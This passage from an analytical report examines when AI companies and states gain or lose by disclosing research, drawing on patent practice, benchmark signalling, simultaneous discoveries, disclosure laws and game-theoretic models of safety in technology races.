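OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is better evidence of a safety motive. The company described the method but withheld the full model for nine months, citing possible misuse. It made this decision more than a year before it sold access to any model. By the time it released GPT-4, it had a business to protect. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for secrecy at that point and that safety would matter more later.

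The two motives now often appear together. OpenAI promises in *Research acceleration* (2026) to keep reporting on its use of AI in research while protecting "security and proprietary information". An outsider usually can't tell which of the two a given omission protects, or whether a government asked for it. Commercial motives can also suppress safety information. In Ding's model, advanced companies withhold warnings that would speed up their rivals.

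### Patents do little to exclude rivals

AI companies hold patents. Google applied for a patent on the transformer before publishing the design, and received the patent in 2019. Its competitors kept building transformers, and Google is not known to have sued any of them for infringement.

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not make patent claims against it or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) argues that these exceptions are very broad. A successful competitor harms OpenAI commercially, so a court would have to decide what "harm" covers. Crouch (2024), a patent scholar, thought such ambiguities might make the pledge more a publicity move than a real commitment.

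OpenAI's filings also suggest that it wants patents it could use. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that it had obtained nine American patents, some within nine or ten months of filing, through a fast-track procedure that costs more and shortens the patent's term. The most obvious explanation was that OpenAI wanted to enforce the patents or bargain with them. A patent can discourage lawsuits from others even if its owner never goes to court.

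Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to rely on patents for its main research. PatentVest, a patent analytics company, found that Anthropic owned about seventeen patent families (groups of filings on the same invention). Anthropic had filed only about one of these itself, covering an AI agent that operates a computer, and had bought nearly all the rest. PatentVest concluded that both companies patent products and leave the underlying science unpatented. Applications stay confidential for about eighteen months, so the companies may have filed more than are public.

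AI companies have good reasons not to patent a training method. Training takes place on private computers, so a company would struggle to prove that a rival had copied its method. The technology also moves faster than the patent system. One recent estimate suggests that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 32-fold in the eighteen months before a patent application becomes public.

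Without strong patents, a leader can't drive out a rival by shrinking the patent they are both racing for. Unlike the leader in the earlier licensing example, it also can't easily charge for what it reveals. But a leader that wants to deter rivals can publish without damaging a patent it hopes to win.

### Large rivals rarely give up

Under the exit threshold given earlier, a company that must spend another $100 billion for a 10% chance of winning should continue if it expects the prize to exceed $1 trillion.

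AI companies and their investors expect very large prizes. In October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. Epoch AI expects AI companies' revenue growth, about threefold a year, to slow eventually, but found that it had sped up in 2026. A growing prize makes a company less likely to exit the race, and so do long contracts, because a company that exits still has to pay for the computing it agreed to buy.

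Quitting saves a company more if it can resell its computing power, but the company may prefer to use that power for something else. Some evidence of this comes from August 2026, when OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model. Within a week, the computing power it devoted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the decline. If a leader could discourage a rival from one project, the rival might likewise move its computers to the next one.

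Google has stayed in the race despite falling behind. Fortune (2026) describes it as a former front-runner that was trying to catch up for the second time in four years, after its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on too little attention to coding, where OpenAI and Anthropic had done especially well. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes an AI entrepreneur who said that Google had to catch up in coding to be competitive. The leaders' success seems to have drawn attention to coding instead of deterring Google from pursuing it.

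Some smaller companies have left the race. In 2024 most of Inflection AI's staff moved to Microsoft, and Character.AI licensed its technology to Google and moved away from training its own large models. Both companies faced rising costs, and there is little sign that they left because a rival published its research. Disclosure might still discourage a startup that is already running out of money, but such a startup is usually not the rival a leader fears most.

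### Published measures reveal the "what" without the "how"

In Gill's model, a leader helps its rival when it proves how good its result is. AI companies can often prove what an AI model can do without explaining how they trained it, so the proof gives rivals little help.

Independent tests make these claims more credible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The tests covered public models, so a rival can't use the results to judge what a company has not released.

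These figures are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that is over four months of progress, about as long as the gap between closed and open-weight models. Such an error would probably affect competing models similarly, however, so METR's comparisons between them are more reliable than its exact numbers.

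Scores also depend on how a company sets up the test. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup. OpenAI had earlier raised GPT-5.6's score by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its reasoning from previous steps. A verified score is evidence of ability, but a rival that looks only at the highest score may overestimate the leader.

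Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research could reveal more about a company's future lead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't measure this speedup and that measuring it requires evidence from inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

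OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A rival can learn from these figures which tasks are worth handing to agents, but not how to build better agents.

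The companies' own figures don't match forecasts based on public tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current pace. Much of the difference probably arises because real research tasks are messier than test tasks. METR also found weaknesses where success is harder to check. Its staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

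An outside audit can make a company's internal figures more believable without making the evidence public. In October 2026, METR independently assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that the heavily redacted result suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. This is close to an ideal signal in Gill's model, because rivals learn about the lead but get little help in closing it. It would deter rivals only if they were close to giving up, and the large ones don't seem to be.

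### How o1 encouraged followers

With o1, OpenAI revealed a success without revealing the full method. It released a preview on 12 September 2024, said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, and published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more computing time to answer. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

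The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview came out, and the finished model, R1, after 130 days, on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and the full version of o1 solved 79.2%. Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models before the end of 2024. These releases fit Choi's idea that a success encourages rivals by showing that a problem is solvable. OpenAI had also pointed its rivals toward the approach.

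DeepSeek might have developed R1 even without the news of o1. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. It may also have learned from the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek later said that it had not done this deliberately, but that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The 130 days therefore don't cleanly measure the effect of news alone.

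DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its training method and two approaches that had failed. Within a week, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on a simple number game, for about $30. This was far easier than matching R1, but it shows how much faster others can move when they have the method.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, mentioned earlier, was even quicker, but its cause is disputed. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort began on 1 September 2026, after researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, had been solved. OpenAI set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones, using roughly 10,000 agents and spending millions of dollars. A week later, it announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.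 Altman said that after hearing about a success by Anthropic's models, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on a closely related problem with an Anthropic researcher, alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI before they could publish. Altman replied that the two approaches appeared to be different. Secrecy failed to protect the lead even before anyone had published, whether OpenAI had a hint about the method or needed only the news of success.

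OpenAI did not intend to claim the $1 million prize. It presented the proof as evidence of how fast its systems were improving, and valued that signal more than the prize.

### Two refutations on the same day

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released computer-checked proofs refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how quickly a computer can solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that its model made the discovery on 16 October and needed no human input. OpenAI's model found an algorithm the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Both companies described the discoveries as independent or, in Anthropic's words, concurrent.

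Neither company could have kept the result to itself for even a day, and if one had stayed silent, the other's publication would have made it public ten days later. A leader that expects this loses little by publishing, and may gain by publishing first, since credit goes to whoever announces a result first.

The timing was probably not pure chance. If a rival were equally likely to find a result on any day of the following year, the chance of finding it on the first day would be 1 in 365. More likely, both companies' models had become good enough at about the same time, and both were trying them on famous problems. The events of September had already shown that such attempts could succeed, and that news may have encouraged more of them, even if neither company knew what the other was doing with 3-SAT.

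One coincidence doesn't establish how long secrets usually last. People notice when two companies solve the same famous problem, but not when only one company finds a result. Anthropic did not announce a match for each of the hundreds of other results OpenAI released that month. The refutation also had no commercial value. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. A company would be more hesitant to publish a training method that halved its costs.

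Independent discovery becomes more likely when competitors can use the same AI model. Hall, in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, describes an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers who used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways and produced proofs for the same problem. AI companies keep their strongest models for themselves at first, but once they start selling a model, any secret that customers can rediscover with it won't last long.

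### Leaks through people and products

In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm can hide its dead ends, which is harder when the people who explored them change employers. Departing researchers can't legally take confidential documents, but they know which approaches worked and which failed. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Several of Gemini's leaders left Google in 2026, and a former colleague predicted in a post quoted by Axios that more would follow.

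Rivals can learn from a company's products by training on its models' answers, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. Hiding a model's reasoning only partly prevents this. Customers also reveal their own work to the company whose tools they use. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI denied accessing the two researchers' specific data. It said de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out.

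These leaks lower the value of secrecy but don't remove it. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of learning a method soon through staff, products or its own research. Publishing the method then adds only 40 percentage points to the rival's chance of having it, instead of 100. In the first section's two-stage race, the leader's loss from publishing would fall from 25 percentage points to 10. The leader would still need some benefit from publishing to make up for those 10 points.

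### What the law requires

Until recently, AI companies decided for themselves what to publish, even when they had promised to be open. Google had publicly committed to transparency at an international AI summit, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company released only a six-page report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, three weeks after making the model publicly available. British lawmakers complained that the report lacked any substantive detail about outside testing. Google said it stood by its testing and reporting.

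California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, replaced some of these promises with legal duties. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. But companies can remove trade secrets from what they publish.

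The EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose more technical information, but most of it goes to regulators. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they designed and trained the models and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data and tell companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

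Both laws therefore let companies keep most enabling knowledge private, but they change what rivals can infer. If every company has to publish a risk assessment when it releases a model, publishing one no longer shows confidence or commitment, and a missing report may mean only that the company has broken the law. For unreleased models, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but not to publish them. A leader can still choose whether to reveal its most advanced work, and rivals still have to guess what its silence means.

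OpenAI supports requiring AI companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's chief scientist called for both mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Safety concerns may fully explain this position, but it also makes commercial sense. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, a firm that discloses its failures to a secretive rival gives that rival an advantage. A disclosure rule that applied to every company would let each be open without falling behind.

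### More than two competitors

Publishing becomes more costly when there are more followers to learn from it. In the first section's two-stage race, if all firms work at the same rate and nobody quits, adding followers changes the leader's chance of winning as follows:

| Followers | Leader's chance if it stays silent | Leader's chance if it publishes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 33% |
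| 4 | 50% | 20% |

Publishing reduces the leader's chance of winning by a third when it has one follower and by 60% when it has four. To improve the leader's chance, publishing would also have to deter all four followers. If only three quit, the leader would face one equal rival and have a 50% chance, slightly below the 50.2% it had before publishing.

Secrets also last less long when there are more competitors. If one rival would take a year on average to find a result, the first of four equally good rivals would find it after three months on average. This makes secrecy less valuable, which partly offsets the harm to the leader from helping more followers. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the rivals are to make the discovery themselves.

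There is also more than one prize. Several AI companies sell models at the same time, and one can lead in coding while another leads in science or video. A company that comes second can still earn a lot, so it is less likely to drop out. But sharing results to reach the finish sooner is still hard to justify. By the formula in the previous section, if each stage takes four months on average and the discount rate is 10%, the loser would have to receive about 97% as much as the winner for sharing to be worthwhile.

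The leader also changes over time. Google was ahead when it published the transformer but had fallen behind by the time it needed to respond to ChatGPT. Models of a single race leave out the possibility that a company that expects to be a follower again may value a habit of openness among its competitors, even if it would prefer secrecy in the current race.

| Assumption | Evidence from AI companies | What it supports or weakens |
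|---|---|---|
| Patents exclude rivals | OpenAI pledges defensive use, with broad exceptions. It and Anthropic mostly patent products. | Weakens publishing to shrink or block a patent, and charging rivals for what a leader reveals |
| A rival can be made to exit | Large companies have made long commitments, and Google stayed after falling behind. Some startups left, apparently because of cost. | Weakens deterrence of large rivals, but leaves some room for deterring small ones |
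| Progress is private, and a leader can prove it | Outside tests and audits verify some abilities without revealing methods. Unreleased models remain largely hidden. | Supports revealing only part of an advance |
| Knowledge leaks mainly through publication | Rivals matched o1 within months. OpenAI and Anthropic made the same discovery on one day. Staff and products also carry knowledge. | Weakens the case for secrecy, and supports the idea that news of success encourages rivals |
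| Disclosure is voluntary | SB 53 and the EU AI Act require reports on risk but protect trade secrets. | Weakens silence as a signal for released models, but not for unreleased ones |
| Two competitors race for one prize | Several companies compete, earn revenue at the same time and take turns in the lead. | Weakens deterrence and full publication, and supports open release by followers that earn money elsewhere |

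## Disclosure in races between states

States also race to develop new technologies, usually for military power, and the leader has the same choice between publishing and secrecy. Some reasons for publishing don't apply, because no patent office governs such a race. A state can't stop a rival's weapon by publishing the design as prior art, and can't collect royalties from a rival that copies what it reveals.

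A rival state is also less likely to exit than a company. A company that quits loses its investment, but a state that quits may have to live with the winner's military dominance, so it counts avoiding that harm as part of the prize. The exit threshold given earlier implies that a larger prize keeps a competitor in the race even when its chance of winning is small.

A government may not control what researchers in its country publish. The US government ran the Manhattan Project, but private companies do most frontier AI research today. A company that publishes a result gains customers, recruits and prestige, but the whole country is worse off if a rival state catches up as a result.

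Researchers who model these races mostly study the danger of an accident, not the leader's profit. A disaster would harm the leader too, so a leader that can make the race safer by disclosing something may gain even if its rival stays in the race.

### Trading safety for performance

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful but dangerous technology. Each state has a capability *x*, which depends on advantages such as the size of its economy and military budget. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows progress, so the state's performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*.

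The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state receives 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins and the technology works. *η* measures the enmity between the states: a state hardly minds losing when *η* is close to 0, but when *η* is 1, it finds its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

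The state with the better performance doesn't always win. State 1 wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning. When *m* is 10 the chance is 73%, and when *m* is 50 it is over 99%.

Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, when scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this made the race more decisive and the American government more willing to take risks.

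### What states do when they can see each other

Suppose that both states know they are equally capable and have chosen the same safety level. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth *ηs*. But in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

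*s* = 2/(*mη*)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With *η* at 0.9, two level states choose full safety if *m* is 2, but a safety level of only 0.22 if *m* is 10.

Solving the model for unequal states gives these probabilities of disaster, again with *η* at 0.9:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | States are level | Capability gap of 0.5 | Capability gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
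| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |
| No luck (*m* is infinite) | 100% | 44% | 0% |

Revealing capabilities can therefore raise or lower safety, depending on how large a gap it reveals. If states discover a large gap, they take more care, because the leader can do so and still stay ahead, and the follower gains little by cutting corners. But they cut safety sharply if they discover they are close, since a small improvement in performance could decide the race.

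When capabilities are private, each state knows only its own. A capable state expects to be ahead and chooses more safety, while a weak one expects to be behind and takes more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that don't know even their own capabilities. These states are unsure whether reducing safety would help them, so this case is always at least as safe as the case of private capabilities.

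Public information is usually less risky than private information, but not when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where *η* is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. An *m* of 6 is not extreme, since a performance lead of 0.1 then gives a state only a 65% chance of winning.

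The order changes because evenly matched states respond strongly to decisiveness. When luck matters more, they have much less to gain by cutting corners, so they quickly become safer. Under private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that assume they are behind, and these weak states change their behaviour more slowly.

These results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states test the technology during the race, each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, so both choose less safety. If the loser's safety choice affects the risk as much as the winner's, the risk of disaster in a race between two level states rises from 56% to 76% when *m* is 5.

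### Why an earlier model found information dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had warned that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities. Their model has the same trade-off between safety and performance, but luck plays no part, so the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses just enough risk to make overtaking it unattractive. Its safety equals the gap in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, its safety is *x*/(1 + *η*), again up to 1. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *μ*:

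| Enmity (*η*) | Highest capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 67% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

A higher *μ* means that capability matters more to the outcome than cutting corners, which makes public information relatively more dangerous. Under private information, a careless winner appears only if both teams are weak, and this becomes rare as *μ* grows. Under public information, the teams only have to be close in capability, which is more common. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public information can be safer when enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the third row.

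The two models differ mainly in the role of luck. Armstrong and colleagues study the case in which *m* is infinite, where even a tiny lead justifies sacrificing a lot of safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues obtain the same result for highly decisive races and the opposite result when luck matters more. Even without luck, the risk can be nearly the same under private and public information. It is about 49% under both with the numbers from Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example.

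Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also show when a leader gains from public information. Without luck, the leader always wins, so its payoff is its chance of avoiding a disaster. That chance is higher under public information if the leader is more than 1 + *η* times as capable as the follower, unless the leader would have chosen full safety anyway. Suppose *η* is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.9. The risk is 40% under private information. Under public information, it is zero if the follower's capability is 0.3 and 80% if that capability is 0.8. The follower also benefits when the risk falls, because it prefers losing to a disaster.

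In both models, capabilities are either public or private from the start, and neither state chooses whether to reveal its own. If states could choose, a state's silence would also be informative, as it is in the models of companies.

### When a follower deploys an unsafe technology

The states in these models choose their level of safety once. In practice, a state can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge rises through three levels at random times. Each can see how much the other knows. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The technology is completely safe only at the highest level of knowledge.

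If a follower waits, the leader may win first. Suppose, to simplify, that the follower is certain to lose if it waits, and that deploying its technology now gives it a 9% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and an 80% chance of losing without a disaster. Let the payoff be 0 for winning, −*η* for losing and −1 for a disaster. Deploying reduces the chance of losing by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if 0.2*η* is greater than 0.11, or *η* is above 0.55. If the follower's technology were weaker, with a 1% chance of winning and the same 11% chance of a disaster, *η* would have to be above about 0.92.

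The full model has a similar condition. For a range of risks and rates of progress, the follower deploys an unsafe technology if *η* multiplied by the chance that its deployment ends the race exceeds a threshold. The follower must therefore be both hostile and fairly capable to take this risk. If such a follower catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a safer version and has a reasonable chance of winning later, so a level race is safer than one in which it is behind. If enmity is low or the follower's technology is poor, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up.

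This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that close races are usually the most dangerous. But the states in their model cannot wait for a safer technology, so a close race gives them no reason to be patient. In each model, a follower with almost no chance of winning poses little danger.

The size of the spillover matters to a leader deciding whether to publish. Publishing enabling knowledge could move a harmless follower into the dangerous middle range, where it can build something powerful but doesn't understand it well. If a follower is already in this range, giving it enough knowledge to catch up could make the race safer, but the leader would lose its lead.

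Even publishing safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, *η* is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Neither state deploys the most powerful version it can build if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but both deploy it throughout the race if the chance is below about 17%. A discovery that cut the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially. When enmity is high, however, states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, in which case sharing even a small improvement helps.

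### Openness early and late in a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Stafford and colleagues' example is an exception, but it depends on rivals holding back only because their best technology is too risky.

Bostrom expects openness about source code and scientific results to be mostly beneficial in the short run, because more people can use existing techniques and researchers repeat less of one another's work. The danger comes near the end of a race to build AI that is far more capable than people. If every competitor has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the front, and the leader may be unable to pause. Suppose making such an AI system safe takes six months after everything else is finished. The leader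 must then be more than six months ahead to do this work and still be first.

A competitor could publish early in the race and become secretive later. Much of what it published would probably have spread anyway by the final stage, so it would lose little by publishing early. But Bostrom points out that a competitor that can reverse its policy has not made a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Rivals would have less reason to slow down or cooperate.

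When everyone has the same algorithms, the outcome of the race depends more on computing power and data. A state with more computing power can therefore publish algorithms and keep part of its lead. The United States has tried to preserve an advantage in computing power over China by subsidising chip production at home and, in 2022, tightening its restrictions on chip exports.

Bostrom separates openness about methods from openness about capabilities. If companies reveal what their AI systems can do, a government can see when it might need to take control of a project. Publishing methods lets more groups in more countries do the same work, so taking over one company gives the government less control. A government that wants to keep a lead might therefore want companies to report their capabilities, at least to officials, but keep their methods secret.

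### How militaries decide what to reveal

Military planners have long faced a similar choice. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) study military capabilities that work only if the enemy doesn't know about them. A hidden capability can't deter anyone, but revealing it may allow the enemy to defeat it. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it and the enemy might struggle to counter it.

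Their main example, described in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), is American submarine tracking during the Cold War. In the 1960s, the United States became very good at following Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. It kept this secret because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and they took countermeasures. The United States needed years to recover even part of the capability.

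Planners can also reveal a capability while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect, and reportedly fed Soviet intelligence false details about how they worked. As of 1988, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. The disclosure may have strengthened deterrence, but Green and Long do not show that it changed any Soviet decision. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes the related point that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding the technical data. Companies do the same in press releases when they describe what a technology does but not how it works.

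A state may also reveal a capability because it wants its rival to respond. Mahnken suggests in *Selective Disclosure* that an incomplete disclosure can make a competitor waste money on defences against something it only partly understands. This resembles steering a rival into a dead end. The tactic works only if the spending doesn't also make the rival more dangerous.

Most AI capabilities, such as writing software, still work when a rival knows about them, unlike submarine tracking. With these, a leader has more reason to worry about imitation than about countermeasures. Cyberattacks that exploit a particular software flaw are an exception, since the target can fix the flaw.

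### Whether a visible lead would deter China

The United States and China can see much of what the other has released. American researchers can download China's open-weight models and examine them directly. Chinese researchers can study the answers of closed American models and read American companies' published capability figures. Neither country can easily see the other's unreleased models or secret military work. The public-information case therefore fits released models, but the private-information case is a better fit for the most advanced systems.

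History offers more support for mobilisation than for deterrence. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, it proved that it was ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, then gave it priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. From 1964 to 1966, the country spent over 4% of its federal budget on its space agency, NASA. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this response to the small gap between the two countries. The size of the gap is easier to judge now than it was then, and a leader deciding whether to reveal its lead has to guess how large the rival will think it is.

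A false claim to be ahead can also prompt a rival to speed up. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 such missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. That information would have revealed Soviet weakness, so the case doesn't show that proof of a real lead would have deterred the United States.

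Emery-Xu and colleagues use nuclear weapons as an example of public information calming a race. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and have not joined the race. But states that sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also get help with civilian nuclear technology and risk retaliation if they build a bomb. These incentives could explain much of their restraint, and no comparable agreement rewards China for staying behind in AI.

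China is also much closer to the leader than those countries were. Its best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed American ones, and Chinese companies released their own reasoning models soon after OpenAI revealed o1. The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as important to their security. If *η* were close to 1, the United States would have to be almost twice as capable as China to gain from public information in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Nobody can measure capability on that scale, but a lead of a few months doesn't look large enough.

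Showing a lead is therefore more likely to mobilise China than to deter it. A much larger lead might have a different effect, but a follower that expects to lose permanently could also turn to sabotage or attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states may attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. South Africa had similar reasons for secrecy when it built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and it avoided both an arms race with its rivals and a strong international response.

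Secrecy can also be dangerous if it makes a rival imagine the worst. The United States pursued the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how little progress Germany had made. A leader could try to reduce such fears by disclosing what it is not building, or how carefully it tests its systems. The rival would still need a way to verify these claims, since a state racing in secret would also gain by making them.

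### When companies find weaknesses in encryption

Suppose American AI companies found weaknesses in widely used encryption. A spy agency might want them to keep the results secret and pause the research so that it could exploit the weaknesses. But a pause at a few American companies would not stop anyone else from finding the same weaknesses, and it could delay replacing the vulnerable encryption.

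A weakness in encryption resembles the submarine-tracking secret, because a spy agency can exploit it only until the other side changes its methods. But American banks, companies and government offices may use the same encryption as the agency's targets. Keeping the weakness secret leaves them exposed too. Suppose that exploiting it is worth *v* to the United States, that a rival's use of it would cost *d*, and that the rival has a probability *r* of finding it. Leaving the weakness in place is worthwhile only if

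*r* < *v*/*d*

If the damage would be five times the benefit, keeping the weakness secret is worthwhile only if the chance that a rival finds it is below 20%. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, so a government should hesitate to assume the chance is so low. A Chinese laboratory may be less likely than another leading American company to match an American discovery, but the relevant rivals include every state and criminal group that could use the weakness.

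This calculation favours repairing the encryption but not publishing the full attack immediately, because attackers could exploit the details before users have changed their systems. The companies could first give the details to the people responsible for repairs and publish them later. Other states would learn that weaknesses exist even from an announcement without technical details. Like news of a rival's success in Choi's model, this might encourage them to look for the weaknesses themselves, which would leave less time for the repairs.
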